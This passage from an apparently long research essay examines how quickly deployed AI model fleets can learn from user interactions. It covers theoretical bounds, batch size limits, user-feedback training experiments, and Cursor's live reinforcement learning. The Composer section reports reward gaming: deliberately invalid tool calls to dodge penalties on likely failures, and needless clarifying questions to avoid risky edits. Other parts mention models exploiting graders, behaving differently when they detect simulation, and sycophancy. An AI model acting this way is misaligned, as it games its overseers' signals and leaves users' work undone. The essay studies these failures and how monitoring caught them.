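The earlier example of a ten-stage skill assumed one update per stage, which is at the slow end of the possible range. With d = 10 and a million episodes per cycle, the lower bound for ten stages is about 1.4 rounds, while the method of Huang and colleagues needs ten.

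### How the worst case differs from a real fleet

The lower bound describes the worst case. For any learning method, some task is this hard, but many tasks are easier. Huang and colleagues note that the number of rounds could fall if episodes began at many different points of the task. A fleet's episodes often do. For example, a user may ask for help with an appeal after a human lawyer has handled the trial, so the model can gain experience of late stages before it does well at the early ones. Text about a task can also teach a model something about stages it has never reached. For both reasons, a fleet should usually need fewer rounds than a learner that has no prior knowledge and starts every episode at the first step.

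The bound already allows the learner to base each action on everything that has happened since the episode began, which corresponds to in-context learning. But it assumes that the learner carries no memory from one episode to another until the deployment ends. A shared store of written rules, like the one that Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested on bank-service tasks, breaks that assumption. One copy could write down the first six numbers of the lock, and the next copy could start from there on the same day. For knowledge that fits in writing, such a store adds many small updates between retraining cycles, so a long cycle does less harm.

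*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) supports the general conclusion with a separate proof. The proof covers learners that must fix their update schedule in advance, and it concerns regret over the whole learning period instead of the quality of the final policy. It shows that the number of batches must grow at least in proportion to the sum of a bandit term and a stage term. The bandit term is log log of the total number of episodes. The stage term is the number of steps divided by the logarithm of the total number of episodes, with the number of available actions as the base. For 100 steps, ten actions and a billion episodes, the bandit term is about 5 and the stage term about 11. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 would leave the bandit term unchanged but increase the stage term to about 111.

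### How much data a single training step can use

Hinton's argument for fast learning relies on many copies averaging the changes to their weights, and this averaging has its own limit. At each training step, the computer uses a batch of examples to work out which changes to the weights would reduce the error fastest, a quantity called the gradient, and then changes the weights slightly in that direction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, point out that each step has to wait for the one before it, and that larger batches are one way to do more of the work in parallel.

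But the gain from larger batches runs out. Individual examples give noisy estimates of the right direction, and averaging removes the noise. Once the average is accurate, more examples merely confirm it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this with the formula

ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + B_noise/B)

ΔL is the reduction in error from one step, and ΔL_max is the reduction from a step in exactly the right direction. B is the number of examples in the batch. B_noise is the gradient noise scale, which is roughly the variation between the gradients of single examples divided by the squared size of the average gradient.

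The formula also implies a trade-off between the number of steps and the number of examples that a training run needs to reach a given level of skill:

| Batch size | Progress per step, as a share of the maximum | Steps, compared with the minimum | Examples, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to B_noise | 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times B_noise | 91% | 1.1 times | 11 times |
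| 100 times B_noise | 99% | 1.01 times | 101 times |

Going from 10 to 100 times the noise scale uses about nine times as much data and shortens the run by only 8%.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the idea on eight kinds of task. The largest useful batch ranged from about 20 images for a simple image model to more than 10 million observations for a program that played the team video game Dota 2. This batch size grew during training because models first learn the easy lessons that most examples share. McCandlish and colleagues also expected the noise scale to be larger where rewards are rare or come late. Pooling should therefore help most on difficult tasks with sparse feedback, and much of a fleet's work is like this.

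The derivation assumes an idealised training method, and later measurements show that the noise scale is only a rough guide for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the largest useful batch directly. They took saved versions of two language models, continued training each with different batch sizes, and looked for the size above which results got worse for the same amount of text. That size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Estimates based on the noise scale were several orders of magnitude too low.

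Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, recorded the noise scale in 433 training runs and found values of up to about a million tokens for language models. It tended to underestimate the useful batch size for models that generate text or images and overestimate it for models that classify images. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats it as a rough guide to where the gains from larger batches begin to fade. Steinhardt used the noise scale to argue that training could absorb a fleet's parallel experience, and his argument is somewhat stronger because language models can use larger batches than the noise scale suggests.

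The limit applies to a single step, and a retraining cycle contains many steps. By the earlier estimate, ChatGPT writes about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, enough to fill 100,000 batches of 17 million tokens. If only 0.015% of that text were usable, 90 days of it would still fill about 1,400 batches. The noise scale therefore limits how much of the work can be done in parallel, but not how much a fleet can learn from one cycle.

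However, more training steps can't replace more deployments, because all the steps in a cycle use experience that the old weights produced. After the first few steps, the data are no longer on-policy, meaning that they come from an older version of the model than the one being trained. A learner that took a thousand more steps on the first million attempts at the lock would learn the first six numbers very thoroughly but nothing about the rest.

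### Parallel learners that explore differently

How much a fleet learns in one cycle also depends on whether its copies try different things. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the figure of 12.5 rounds is for a learner that can deploy a mixture of strategies. If the learner always does the same thing in the same situation, the minimum number of rounds grows in proportion to d times H, which is 1,000 in the example. At one round per quarter, 1,000 rounds would take 250 years.

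Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, studied groups of software agents that learn the same task in parallel and share their data as they go. They argue that the agents need to use new information as it arrives (adaptivity), carry a plan through for long enough to learn from it (commitment), and divide the possibilities among themselves (diversity).

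To show the value of diversity, they simulated a choice between ten corridors, each with a reward that an agent sees only at the far end. In one group, every agent headed for the corridor that could plausibly hold the largest reward. Since the agents had the same information, they all chose the same corridor. This group needed 100,000 agents to match the average regret of a group of 100 agents that spread out.

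In another simulation, agents started in the middle of a chain of 100 points, with a large reward at one end and a large penalty at the other, and didn't know which was which. Some of them guessed again at every step instead of committing to one guess, so they wandered back and forth and almost never reached either end, even when more agents were added.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution was to give each agent a random number, called a seed, at the start. The seed determines how the agent fills gaps in the shared evidence. Agents with different seeds form different plans, and because each agent keeps its seed, it sticks to its plan until real evidence changes it. In a more complex test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a network of 100 points. The group whose agents all followed the same rule had 50% more regret than the seeded group, and the group whose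 agents kept making new guesses had almost three times as much as the seeded group.

These agents learn from one another continuously, which copies with frozen weights do not. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018), includes a group that is more like a fleet. The task was to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it balanced by pushing the cart it was attached to. In this group, each agent drew its own plan at the start and kept it to the end, whatever the others found. The researchers pooled everyone's data only after that, and then tested what the group had learned.

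The group had diversity and commitment but only one round of learning, and adding agents improved its result slowly or not at all. The seeded agents, which also adapted as they went, soon did well with far fewer agents. This directly supports the idea that more parallel experience can't replace updates when a task has to be learned in stages. But all the agents began with no knowledge of the task, so their first plans were little better than random. A language model's first attempts are usually much better.

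Copies of a language model vary a little because they serve different users and choose words with some randomness, but this doesn't lead one group of copies to test one approach for a month while another group tests a different one. A developer could arrange that by giving each group its own standing instructions, which would make them similar to the partly separate groups in the potion game.

### When rare updating is cheap and when it is costly

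Infrequent updates do little harm when the world is stable, the task is short and the copies explore in different ways. Finding the clearest way to explain a refund policy meets these conditions, as long as the policy doesn't change. A reply takes one step, users respond straight away, and a few updates are enough to find a good version. Infrequent updates do much more harm when the world keeps changing or the task is long. A coding model whose users depend on software that changes every week becomes more out of date throughout each cycle. A model that has to run a business from its founding can't practise running it in the fifth year until it can keep it going through the first four.

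Whether to enlarge the fleet or shorten the cycle depends on the same conditions. The table assumes quarterly updates at the start, and its last row uses the earlier example with a million episodes per cycle.

| Type of task | Effect of doubling the fleet | Effect of halving the cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| One-step choices in a stable world | Small once feedback is plentiful | Halves the wait for the first lesson, with little gain later |
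| One-step choices after a sudden change | No reduction in the loss per user | Halves the loss |
| A task with 100 stages | Cuts the minimum from 37 to 33 months | Cuts the minimum from 37 to 19 months |

Halving the cycle also halves the experience in each one, but in the last row this makes no difference to the number of rounds.

*Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, though it accepts periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn. It warns that an environment that looks stable often turns out to be changing once a system has been in use for long enough. It also objects that people usually choose when to retrain, so an update can come only after they notice that the system needs one. Gu and colleagues' results give this objection some support, since their learner needed far fewer updates when its own data determined the timing.

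## Controlled experiments on training from user interactions

The theorems assume that a learner sees the reward for each choice. Users of language models rarely give scores, so researchers first had to find a way to train on what users write. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 therefore test whether such training works, and only a few repeat it for a second or third round. Nearly all use models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Patel estimates that leading models have 5 trillion, more than 350 times as many as the largest of these.

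### How a user's reply changes the weights

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model writes "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Having read the complaint, the model knows what it should have written. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on this hindsight. In their version of self-distillation, one model plays both teacher and student:

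1. The developer takes a logged conversation, the model's answer and the user's next message.
2. The student reads the conversation up to the answer and calculates how likely it was to write each token of that answer.
3. The teacher has the same weights but also reads the user's next message, labelled as a message from the future. It calculates its own probabilities for the same tokens.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

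The signal for each token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave the comma after "Yes" a probability of 60% and the teacher gave it 5%, the signal is ln(5/60), or about −2.5, which strongly discourages the comma. If the student gave "Yes" itself 70% and the teacher gave it 90%, the signal is about +0.25, which slightly encourages the word.

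The method doesn't require anyone to write a better answer or press a button, and it provides a signal for every token, whereas a thumbs-down gives one rating to the whole reply. If the user changes the subject, the two sets of probabilities hardly differ and the weights barely change. But users who leave without replying provide no training signal. The teacher is also no more capable than the student, so it can't use a correction that it can't interpret. It also can't distinguish an honest complaint from an attempt to manipulate the model, a risk that Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge.

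### Results on real conversations

WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, a subset with the roughly 3% of conversations in which users show dissatisfaction, ask for corrections or otherwise react informatively. That share is between the 1% and 10% that the earlier estimates assumed for interactions with a usable signal. About 14,000 WildFeedback conversations contained a follow-up message, and these yielded about 50,000 training examples.

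The researchers trained four small models for one round and compared each with its version from before the training. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights, improved on all the main tests. Qwen3-4B made the largest gain, from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's. But its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Two versions of a third model, Olmo3-7B, gained about a point each on AlpacaEval.

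Filtering helped but wasn't essential. Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on AlpacaEval when trained on a random WildChat sample of the same size, though it lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts. The users' reactions mattered more than the logged answers. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers halved its AlpacaEval score.

A second team got the opposite result. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, ran the same method on 15,000 examples from WildFB, another dataset drawn from WildChat, and Qwen3-8B got worse on every test. This was not an exact replication, because the examples were different and the team trained only a low-rank adapter, the thin added layer described earlier. The team also had a method of its own to promote, called SLIFT, which did better:

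| Test of Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, Kleine Buening and colleagues | Self-distillation, rerun by Li and colleagues | SLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of answers) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 44.5 → 41.8 | 44.5 → 47.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 82.6 → 79.8 | 82.6 → 86.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.3 → 60.5 | 62.3 → 62.2 |

SLIFT splits a user's message into separate points and sorts them into three types. A factual correction is necessary for any valid answer, so the model should learn it as default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy is an optional refinement that suits only some answers. An unrelated request for a poem gives no information about the previous answer. SLIFT trains one adapter on the necessary corrections through self-distillation, and a second adapter to decide when an answer needs an optional refinement.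 In the real feedback, Qwen3-8B classed only 19% of the points as necessary corrections, 43% as optional and 38% as nothing to learn from, so most feedback should not change how the model responds to other users.

With SLIFT, the larger Ministral3-14B also gained 2.5 to 4 points on the first two tests and stayed level on the third. In both teams' experiments, one round of training on real conversations usually added a few points at most, and whether there was any gain depended on the method.

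### Whether later rounds keep adding

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole cycle in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. The model works on the user's side, and the server that trains it receives only the records of what happened. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights played two text games whose rules they had to work out. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The games returned descriptions of what happened but no scores.

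In each round, the model read a few dozen game records and wrote down general lessons. It then learned, through self-distillation on records of another 1,280 or 6,400 games, to play as if those lessons were still in its context.

| Share of test games won after one round | Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Lessons in the context | 18.2% | 23.8% |
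| Lessons trained into the weights | 21.4% | 31.1% |

Written notes more than doubled the share of wins, but adding more stopped helping as they filled the context, and moving the notes into the weights worked better than keeping them in context. Writing notes before training also mattered. In Sokoban, training on the raw game records left the model at 7.8%, almost where it had started. In Frozen Lake, the 1.7B model learned less from lessons written by the larger Qwen3-4B than from its own.

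A second round of training raised the share of wins again at all three model sizes tested on Frozen Lake. By the third round, the smallest model's responses were about 30% shorter. Its general ability to follow instructions stayed close to the original level, but declined in a variant where the model trained on answers written by the teacher instead of its own. Every round used the same game on a three-by-three grid, so the experiment didn't test whether a model keeps improving when its users bring new kinds of work.

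Li and colleagues tested two rounds on a wider range of tasks. They split the training tasks of MemoryBench, a benchmark for learning from feedback, into two halves. Qwen3-8B learned from feedback on its work on the first half, then the updated model worked on the second half and learned from feedback on that work. Another language model simulated the user who gave the feedback. The table's final column comes from a separate experiment in which the model learned from all the tasks in one update.

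| Method | Before training | After one half | After both halves | One update on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of revised answers | 49.17 | 49.75 | 50.08 | 48.63 |
| Self-distillation | 49.17 | 50.05 | 50.55 | 49.56 |
| SLIFT, first adapter only | 49.17 | 52.72 | 54.34 | 51.88 |
| SLIFT | 49.17 | 53.08 | 54.86 | 55.85 |

Every method improved in both rounds, though by less in the second. SLIFT gained 3.91 points and then 1.78. Part of the second gain may come from having seen more tasks. Isolating the benefit of updating between rounds would have required also running the original model on the second half of the tasks and comparing the results.

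The final column isn't a clean test of more frequent updating. Three of the four methods did better with two updates than with one, but the same three also did better with half the data than with all of it, which more frequent updating can't explain. Either the extra data harmed those methods or the two experiments differed in some other way.

The simulated user also made the task easier. Li and colleagues had another model judge the first piece of feedback in each conversation. That model rated 97% of the simulated feedback as relevant, specific and usable, but only 50% of the real users' feedback, even though the latter came from WildFB, a collection of conversations chosen for their feedback.

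New experience appears to matter more than repeated study of old experience. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) had agents write and revise reusable instructions over three rounds, using the same records of past attempts each time. The gains shrank from round to round on all six benchmarks. The experiment didn't change the agents' weights, but the pattern is consistent with the combination lock example.

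### Learning from a few experts

A developer could also ask a few experts for detailed comments instead of relying on many users. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how much this could reduce the supervision needed. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the stronger model, planned experiments in AI alignment research. Larger Claude models took the place of human experts.

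For comparison, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded samples and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then replaced most of the expert's grading with a cheap grader, built from the same model as the student. A student trained this way soon learns to exploit the grader's blind spots, and the grader's scores rise while the expert's fall. Ye and Benton therefore paused training at intervals, collected the expert's written comments on the student's latest work, and used them to update the grader.

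The table shows how much of the gain from direct training each method achieved, and how much less expert grading it needed.

| Type of grader | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged cheap grader | 8% | 39% |
| Expert comments used to write the grader's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times less | About 35%, with 30 times less |
| Grader retrained on expert comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times less, or 100%, with 3 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |

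With the stronger model, the unchanged grader was already good enough that better instructions added nothing, but retraining its weights still closed the whole gap. The written comments also mattered. When Ye and Benton trained a grader for Qwen3-8B on the expert's scores alone, the student began to exploit it within 200 training steps in every round.

The experiment also gives a reason to update more than once. The grader agreed less with the expert as the student changed, so comments on an old version's work became a poorer guide to the new version's work. But the evidence is thin, with only two tasks and one or two runs of each method. A human expert might also be less consistent than a model or slower to respond.

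### Whether one user's lessons help another

Patel's case for slow learning assumes that lessons from one workplace are rarely useful in another. The best evidence against this comes from a product that suggests code as programmers type. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes training it on the work of developers at Tencent Cloud. After the model suggests code, the software tracks that place in the file until the programmer moves on. The code the programmer leaves there becomes the training target. Another language model trims this code to a suitable length, and a checking step removes errors and passwords.

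The product had more than 10,000 daily users, who each triggered an average of 273 requests a day. The main training set contained 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. For a model with 6.7 billion weights, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The model had learned when to suggest nothing, so part of the increase in acceptance may come from leaving out weak suggestions.

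The team then gave the model to programmers outside the company. Acceptance was 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for the version without this training, and it was higher in every programming language the team listed. Lessons from one group of users helped another, but these were lessons about writing code in general. The results don't show whether anything the model learned about Tencent's own projects was useful elsewhere, or whether outsiders would have gained more from training on their own work.

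The five-month rise doesn't isolate the effect of repeated learning either, because the team kept improving how it extracted, filtered and mixed the data. Those improvements may account for much of the rise. In a separate test on Python, results generally improved as the team increased the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

Results on business tasks are less favourable. *GDPevo* (2026) had agents write down skills from five training tasks in one field and use them in another. With one method, five of the six transfers between fields made results worse, by up to 5 percentage points when an agent applied skills from finance to the software that companies use to run their operations. With another method, in which the agent reflected on its own attempts, half the transfers helped and the largest loss was one point. Because the skills were written down, these results are indirect evidence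 about training the weights.

*SkillClaw* (2026) argues that one user rarely provides enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a personal quirk, so it proposes pooling many users' sessions.

Patel also argues that a single user's sessions contain too little data to improve a model's weights, but Kleine Buening and colleagues found that they can be enough to improve its style. They had Qwen3-4B summarise posts for a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, and updated the model after every 16 exchanges. After 50 exchanges, or about three updates, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

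This is strong evidence that a few examples can be enough, but only for a preference that the user expresses clearly and consistently. Describing the user's taste in the prompt worked about as well. If two users of one fleet want opposite things, no shared set of weights can give both what they want by default.

### Updating more often with the same amount of feedback

The most direct way to test whether a long retraining cycle slows learning would be to give two copies of a model the same amount of experience with users and update one more often. No published experiment appears to have done this with real users.

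Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, came closest. They trained a 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma on up to 200,000 choices between pairs of answers. A larger model, trained on real people's preferences, simulated the choices. One training method collected all the choices before its only update. Another updated after every 25,600 choices, or about eight times. Others updated after every 64 choices, or about 3,000 times.

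The best frequently updated version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the single-update version's results with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues state that the benefit of periodic updating grows as the period gets shorter. But the best version also chose which answers to compare to learn the most from each choice, so frequent updates can't account for all of the tenfold reduction. Their projection of a thousandfold reduction at a million choices goes well beyond the data. Frequent updating also carried a risk, as earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The team fixed this by adding a small correction to the training signal.

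Other work suggests that a model can wait longer between updates with little loss in performance. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varied how many training steps a model took before the copy that generated its practice answers received the new weights. According to *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), which uses this kind of schedule to design proteins, updating the copy occasionally has proved as effective as updating it constantly. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) goes further, with a method that collects new answers only four times in 4,096 training steps, which is as many times as a fleet that retrains every quarter collects new experience in a year.

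These findings are compatible with the theory. All these experiments drew prompts from a fixed collection and had a score or preference for each answer, as in a bandit problem that doesn't change. None covered a changing world or a task with many successive stages.

Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025), in *Interactive Training*, updated a public system continuously. The system imitates a computer's screen by predicting the next image, and over 14 days it learned from 746 recordings of what its users did. It got visibly better at tasks they often tried, such as opening a browser. But the researchers showed this with selected examples and did not compare the system with a copy trained on the same recordings only at the end of the 14 days.

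## Coding products retrained every few hours

Cursor, a code editor built around AI, is the best-documented commercial product whose developer has retrained its models on live use several times a day. Nearly all the evidence comes from the developer, which sells the product and chose which results to publish. It published them before SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*). By the end of November, the product had become Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

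### Tab and the value of showing nothing

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, for a total of more than 400 million requests a day.

Cursor wanted fewer suggestions that users would reject. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a separate filter that looked at 11 features of the situation and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to show nothing when a suggestion was unlikely to help. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

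0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether it leads to edits elsewhere in the code.

Tab learns from these rewards through a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The method is valid only for suggestions that the current weights produced, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect fresh reactions. That takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles about 25 to 33 million requests.

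The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept 303. Rejections would fall by 30%, from 700 to 487. Programmers got about as much help with fewer interruptions, which is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence that the model got better at writing code. Tencent's code-completion model also raised its acceptance rate partly by learning when to suggest nothing.

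Cursor doesn't report how many updates this took. It also compared the new model only with the old one, not with a copy trained on the same reactions in a single update, so the result can't show how much the short cycle contributed.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Most of its training takes place in simulated programming environments. Cursor can simulate a user's computer well, but simulating the user is much harder. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and then behaves differently. Training on live use avoids both problems.

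Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor does this:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to change the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through fixed tests, including its own benchmark of real software engineering problems.
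5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version to people who let the editor choose a model for them.

The whole process takes about five hours. At that pace, Cursor could release 432 versions in the 90 days that another developer might spend on one retraining cycle.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Suppose users complain that one version of Composer writes too many comments in its code, and an update reduces the habit. If Cursor then trained again on the old complaints, it would keep reducing comments until the model left out useful ones too, a kind of overshoot that Jackson and colleagues warn about. New data would show that users had stopped complaining. User reactions are also noisy. A user may undo a good edit after a change of plan, so each update needs a large batch even when the data are fresh.

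Relying on fresh data also wastes computing time. Cassano calls the live method "pretty inefficient", because training chips sit idle while Cursor waits for new interactions. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts gives a much more precise signal. But a real user makes a request once and has to live with the result, so the model must be good before live training starts, or nobody will use it and provide feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, calls live training the "cherry on top".

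Cassano expects that Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the cycle. Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour, but an agent that works alone for a day can't get feedback on the finished job in five hours.

### How much Composer improved

In Cursor's A/B test of live training on Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%.

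Cursor gives no starting values. If these are relative changes, a starting rate of 80% of edits staying in the code would have risen to about 82%, and a starting rate of 10% of responses drawing a dissatisfied message would have fallen to 9.7%. The shorter wait is the largest change, but a model can respond faster just by writing less.

Cursor also leaves out the number of users, the margin of error and how long the 2.28% gain took. If one five-hour update produced the gain, Composer was learning very quickly. A month at that pace contains 144 updates, so if the gain took a month, the average update added less than 0.02%.

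Changes this small are hard to measure. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new model and editor settings on a fraction of Copilot's users. Those users accepted 4.43% more suggestions, but the margin of error was 7.41 percentage points, so the true effect could have been zero or negative. A test of that size would miss changes as small as Cursor's, though Cursor may have tested on more people.

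The Copilot experiments also show how much results depend on software outside the model. A setting that stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again cut dismissals by 22.4% without any change to the model's weights.

Cursor's later models improved mainly through other methods. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on code and other text, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the main changes for Composer 2.5 as written feedback during training and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor explains that one failed command among hundreds barely affects the reward for a whole session. It therefore inserts a hint at the point of failure, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond as it would have with the hint. This is close to the self-distillation that Kleine Buening and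 colleagues tested, except that the hint doesn't have to come from a user.

Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the changes that live training had made to Composer 1.5's weights did not carry over automatically. Cursor would have had to teach the new models what Composer 1.5 had learned from that training. Zvi Mowshowitz raised the same problem for firms that train local lessons into a model, and here it affects the developer itself.

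### Broken commands and needless questions

During live training, Composer learned to exploit at least two loopholes in its reward. One involved tool calls, the instructions the model uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they counted neither for nor against the model. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because a failed attempt would have counted against it. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, but they don't explain how they discovered the problem.

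The other loophole favoured clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and a response that only asked a question contained no edit to penalise. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 point and a question scores zero. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an edit scores -0.4 on average, so a question scores better even if the request was clear. Composer began to ask questions to put off risky edits. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward to stabilise it.

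Tab's reward works the same way, since showing nothing scores better than showing a suggestion that will probably fail. Cursor wanted this behavior from Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but one who asks Composer for a change and gets an unnecessary question still needs the change made.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done, so each trick amounts to a bug report. That is plausible for faults that annoy users, but much less reassuring for faults they enjoy. When OpenAI tested its sycophantic update in April 2025, users seemed to like the new model, so training on their reactions could have made the problem worse.

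### How fast a bad habit can spread

With a five-hour cycle, a bad habit can become common within days. Suppose Composer avoids 1% of difficult tasks and each update makes this 20% more frequent. After 22 updates, which would take less than five days, it would avoid more than half of them. The same number of quarterly updates would take five and a half years.

A quarterly update usually changes a model far more than one made every five hours, so a habit can appear at full strength in a single release, as sycophancy did in April 2025. Frequent small updates give the developer a chance to see a habit growing in real use and stop it early. For example, the decline in edits by Cursor's model was visible as a trend on a chart.

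Small declines can also add up unnoticed if a developer tests only for sudden ones. If the developer accepts any version that scores no more than 1% below the previous one, and each version scores 0.5% lower, the score falls by almost 10% over 20 updates without any version failing the test. That takes about four days with Cursor's cycle. Also comparing each new version with a fixed, older one would catch the decline.

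Outside testers face a harder problem because, if they need a week to examine a model, Cursor could replace it more than 30 times before they finish.

GitHub Copilot's developers took a slower approach. An AI model graded the suggestions during training, and the developers used users' reactions mainly to decide which version to release. Gong and colleagues tested 24 candidates on users over two phases of development and chose one for release in each phase. They stopped four tests early, in most cases because users were clearly worse off. Many of the other rejected candidates duplicated code, made too many edits or produced less code that users wanted to keep.

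The fixed tests were a poor guide to these results. Gong and colleagues compared test scores with user behaviour in the 20 experiments that ran to completion, and none of the links they highlight was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With only about ten experiments in each phase, they could easily have missed a real link. Still, a five-hour cycle relies heavily on fixed tests, because there is no time to try each version on a small group of users and wait for results.

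### Whether every user teaches the same lesson

Tab's signal fits Patel's view that live training works only when millions of users teach the same lesson. By Ord's measure, the 33 million requests in a two-hour cycle carry no more information than about 11 million tokens of ordinary text, so rare lessons are likely to be indistinguishable from noise.

But users who share an objective can still teach the model different things. An accepted edit earns the same reward at a bank and at a games company, but the model also reads the surrounding code, so it can learn to make different suggestions in each setting. Composer's rewards cover a wider range of behaviour than Tab's because they reflect whole edits and what users write afterwards, so Patel's description fits Tab better. His stronger claim, that no model yet learns separate lessons for separate users, is consistent with both products, because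 Cursor describes one shared set of weights for each product.

Cursor has said it is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work. Live training suits this in principle, since the company could train on the sessions of one customer's programmers. Cursor appears to have published no results. GitHub is starting with something simpler, a version of its model whose input includes the user's preferences for how often suggestions appear and how large they are.

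The best test of training for one organisation comes from Google, and it used a slow cycle. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes training Gemini on about a trillion tokens of company material, including code, reviewers' comments, bug fixes and internal documentation. In September 2025, Google compared the customised model with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 models in a blind trial with 29,000 of its developers over seven working days. Accepted code from the customised model was 16.8% more likely to survive into the final version, and developers needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation to get what they wanted. The ordinary model had particular trouble with Google's internal build rules.

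This is strong evidence that weights can hold useful local knowledge. The gain in surviving code is about seven times the gain Cursor reported for edits that stay in the code, though the measures differ. Some developers had evidently got used to the customised model before the trial, since those given the ordinary one complained of a drop in quality and looked for ways around the experiment. That may have made the difference somewhat larger.

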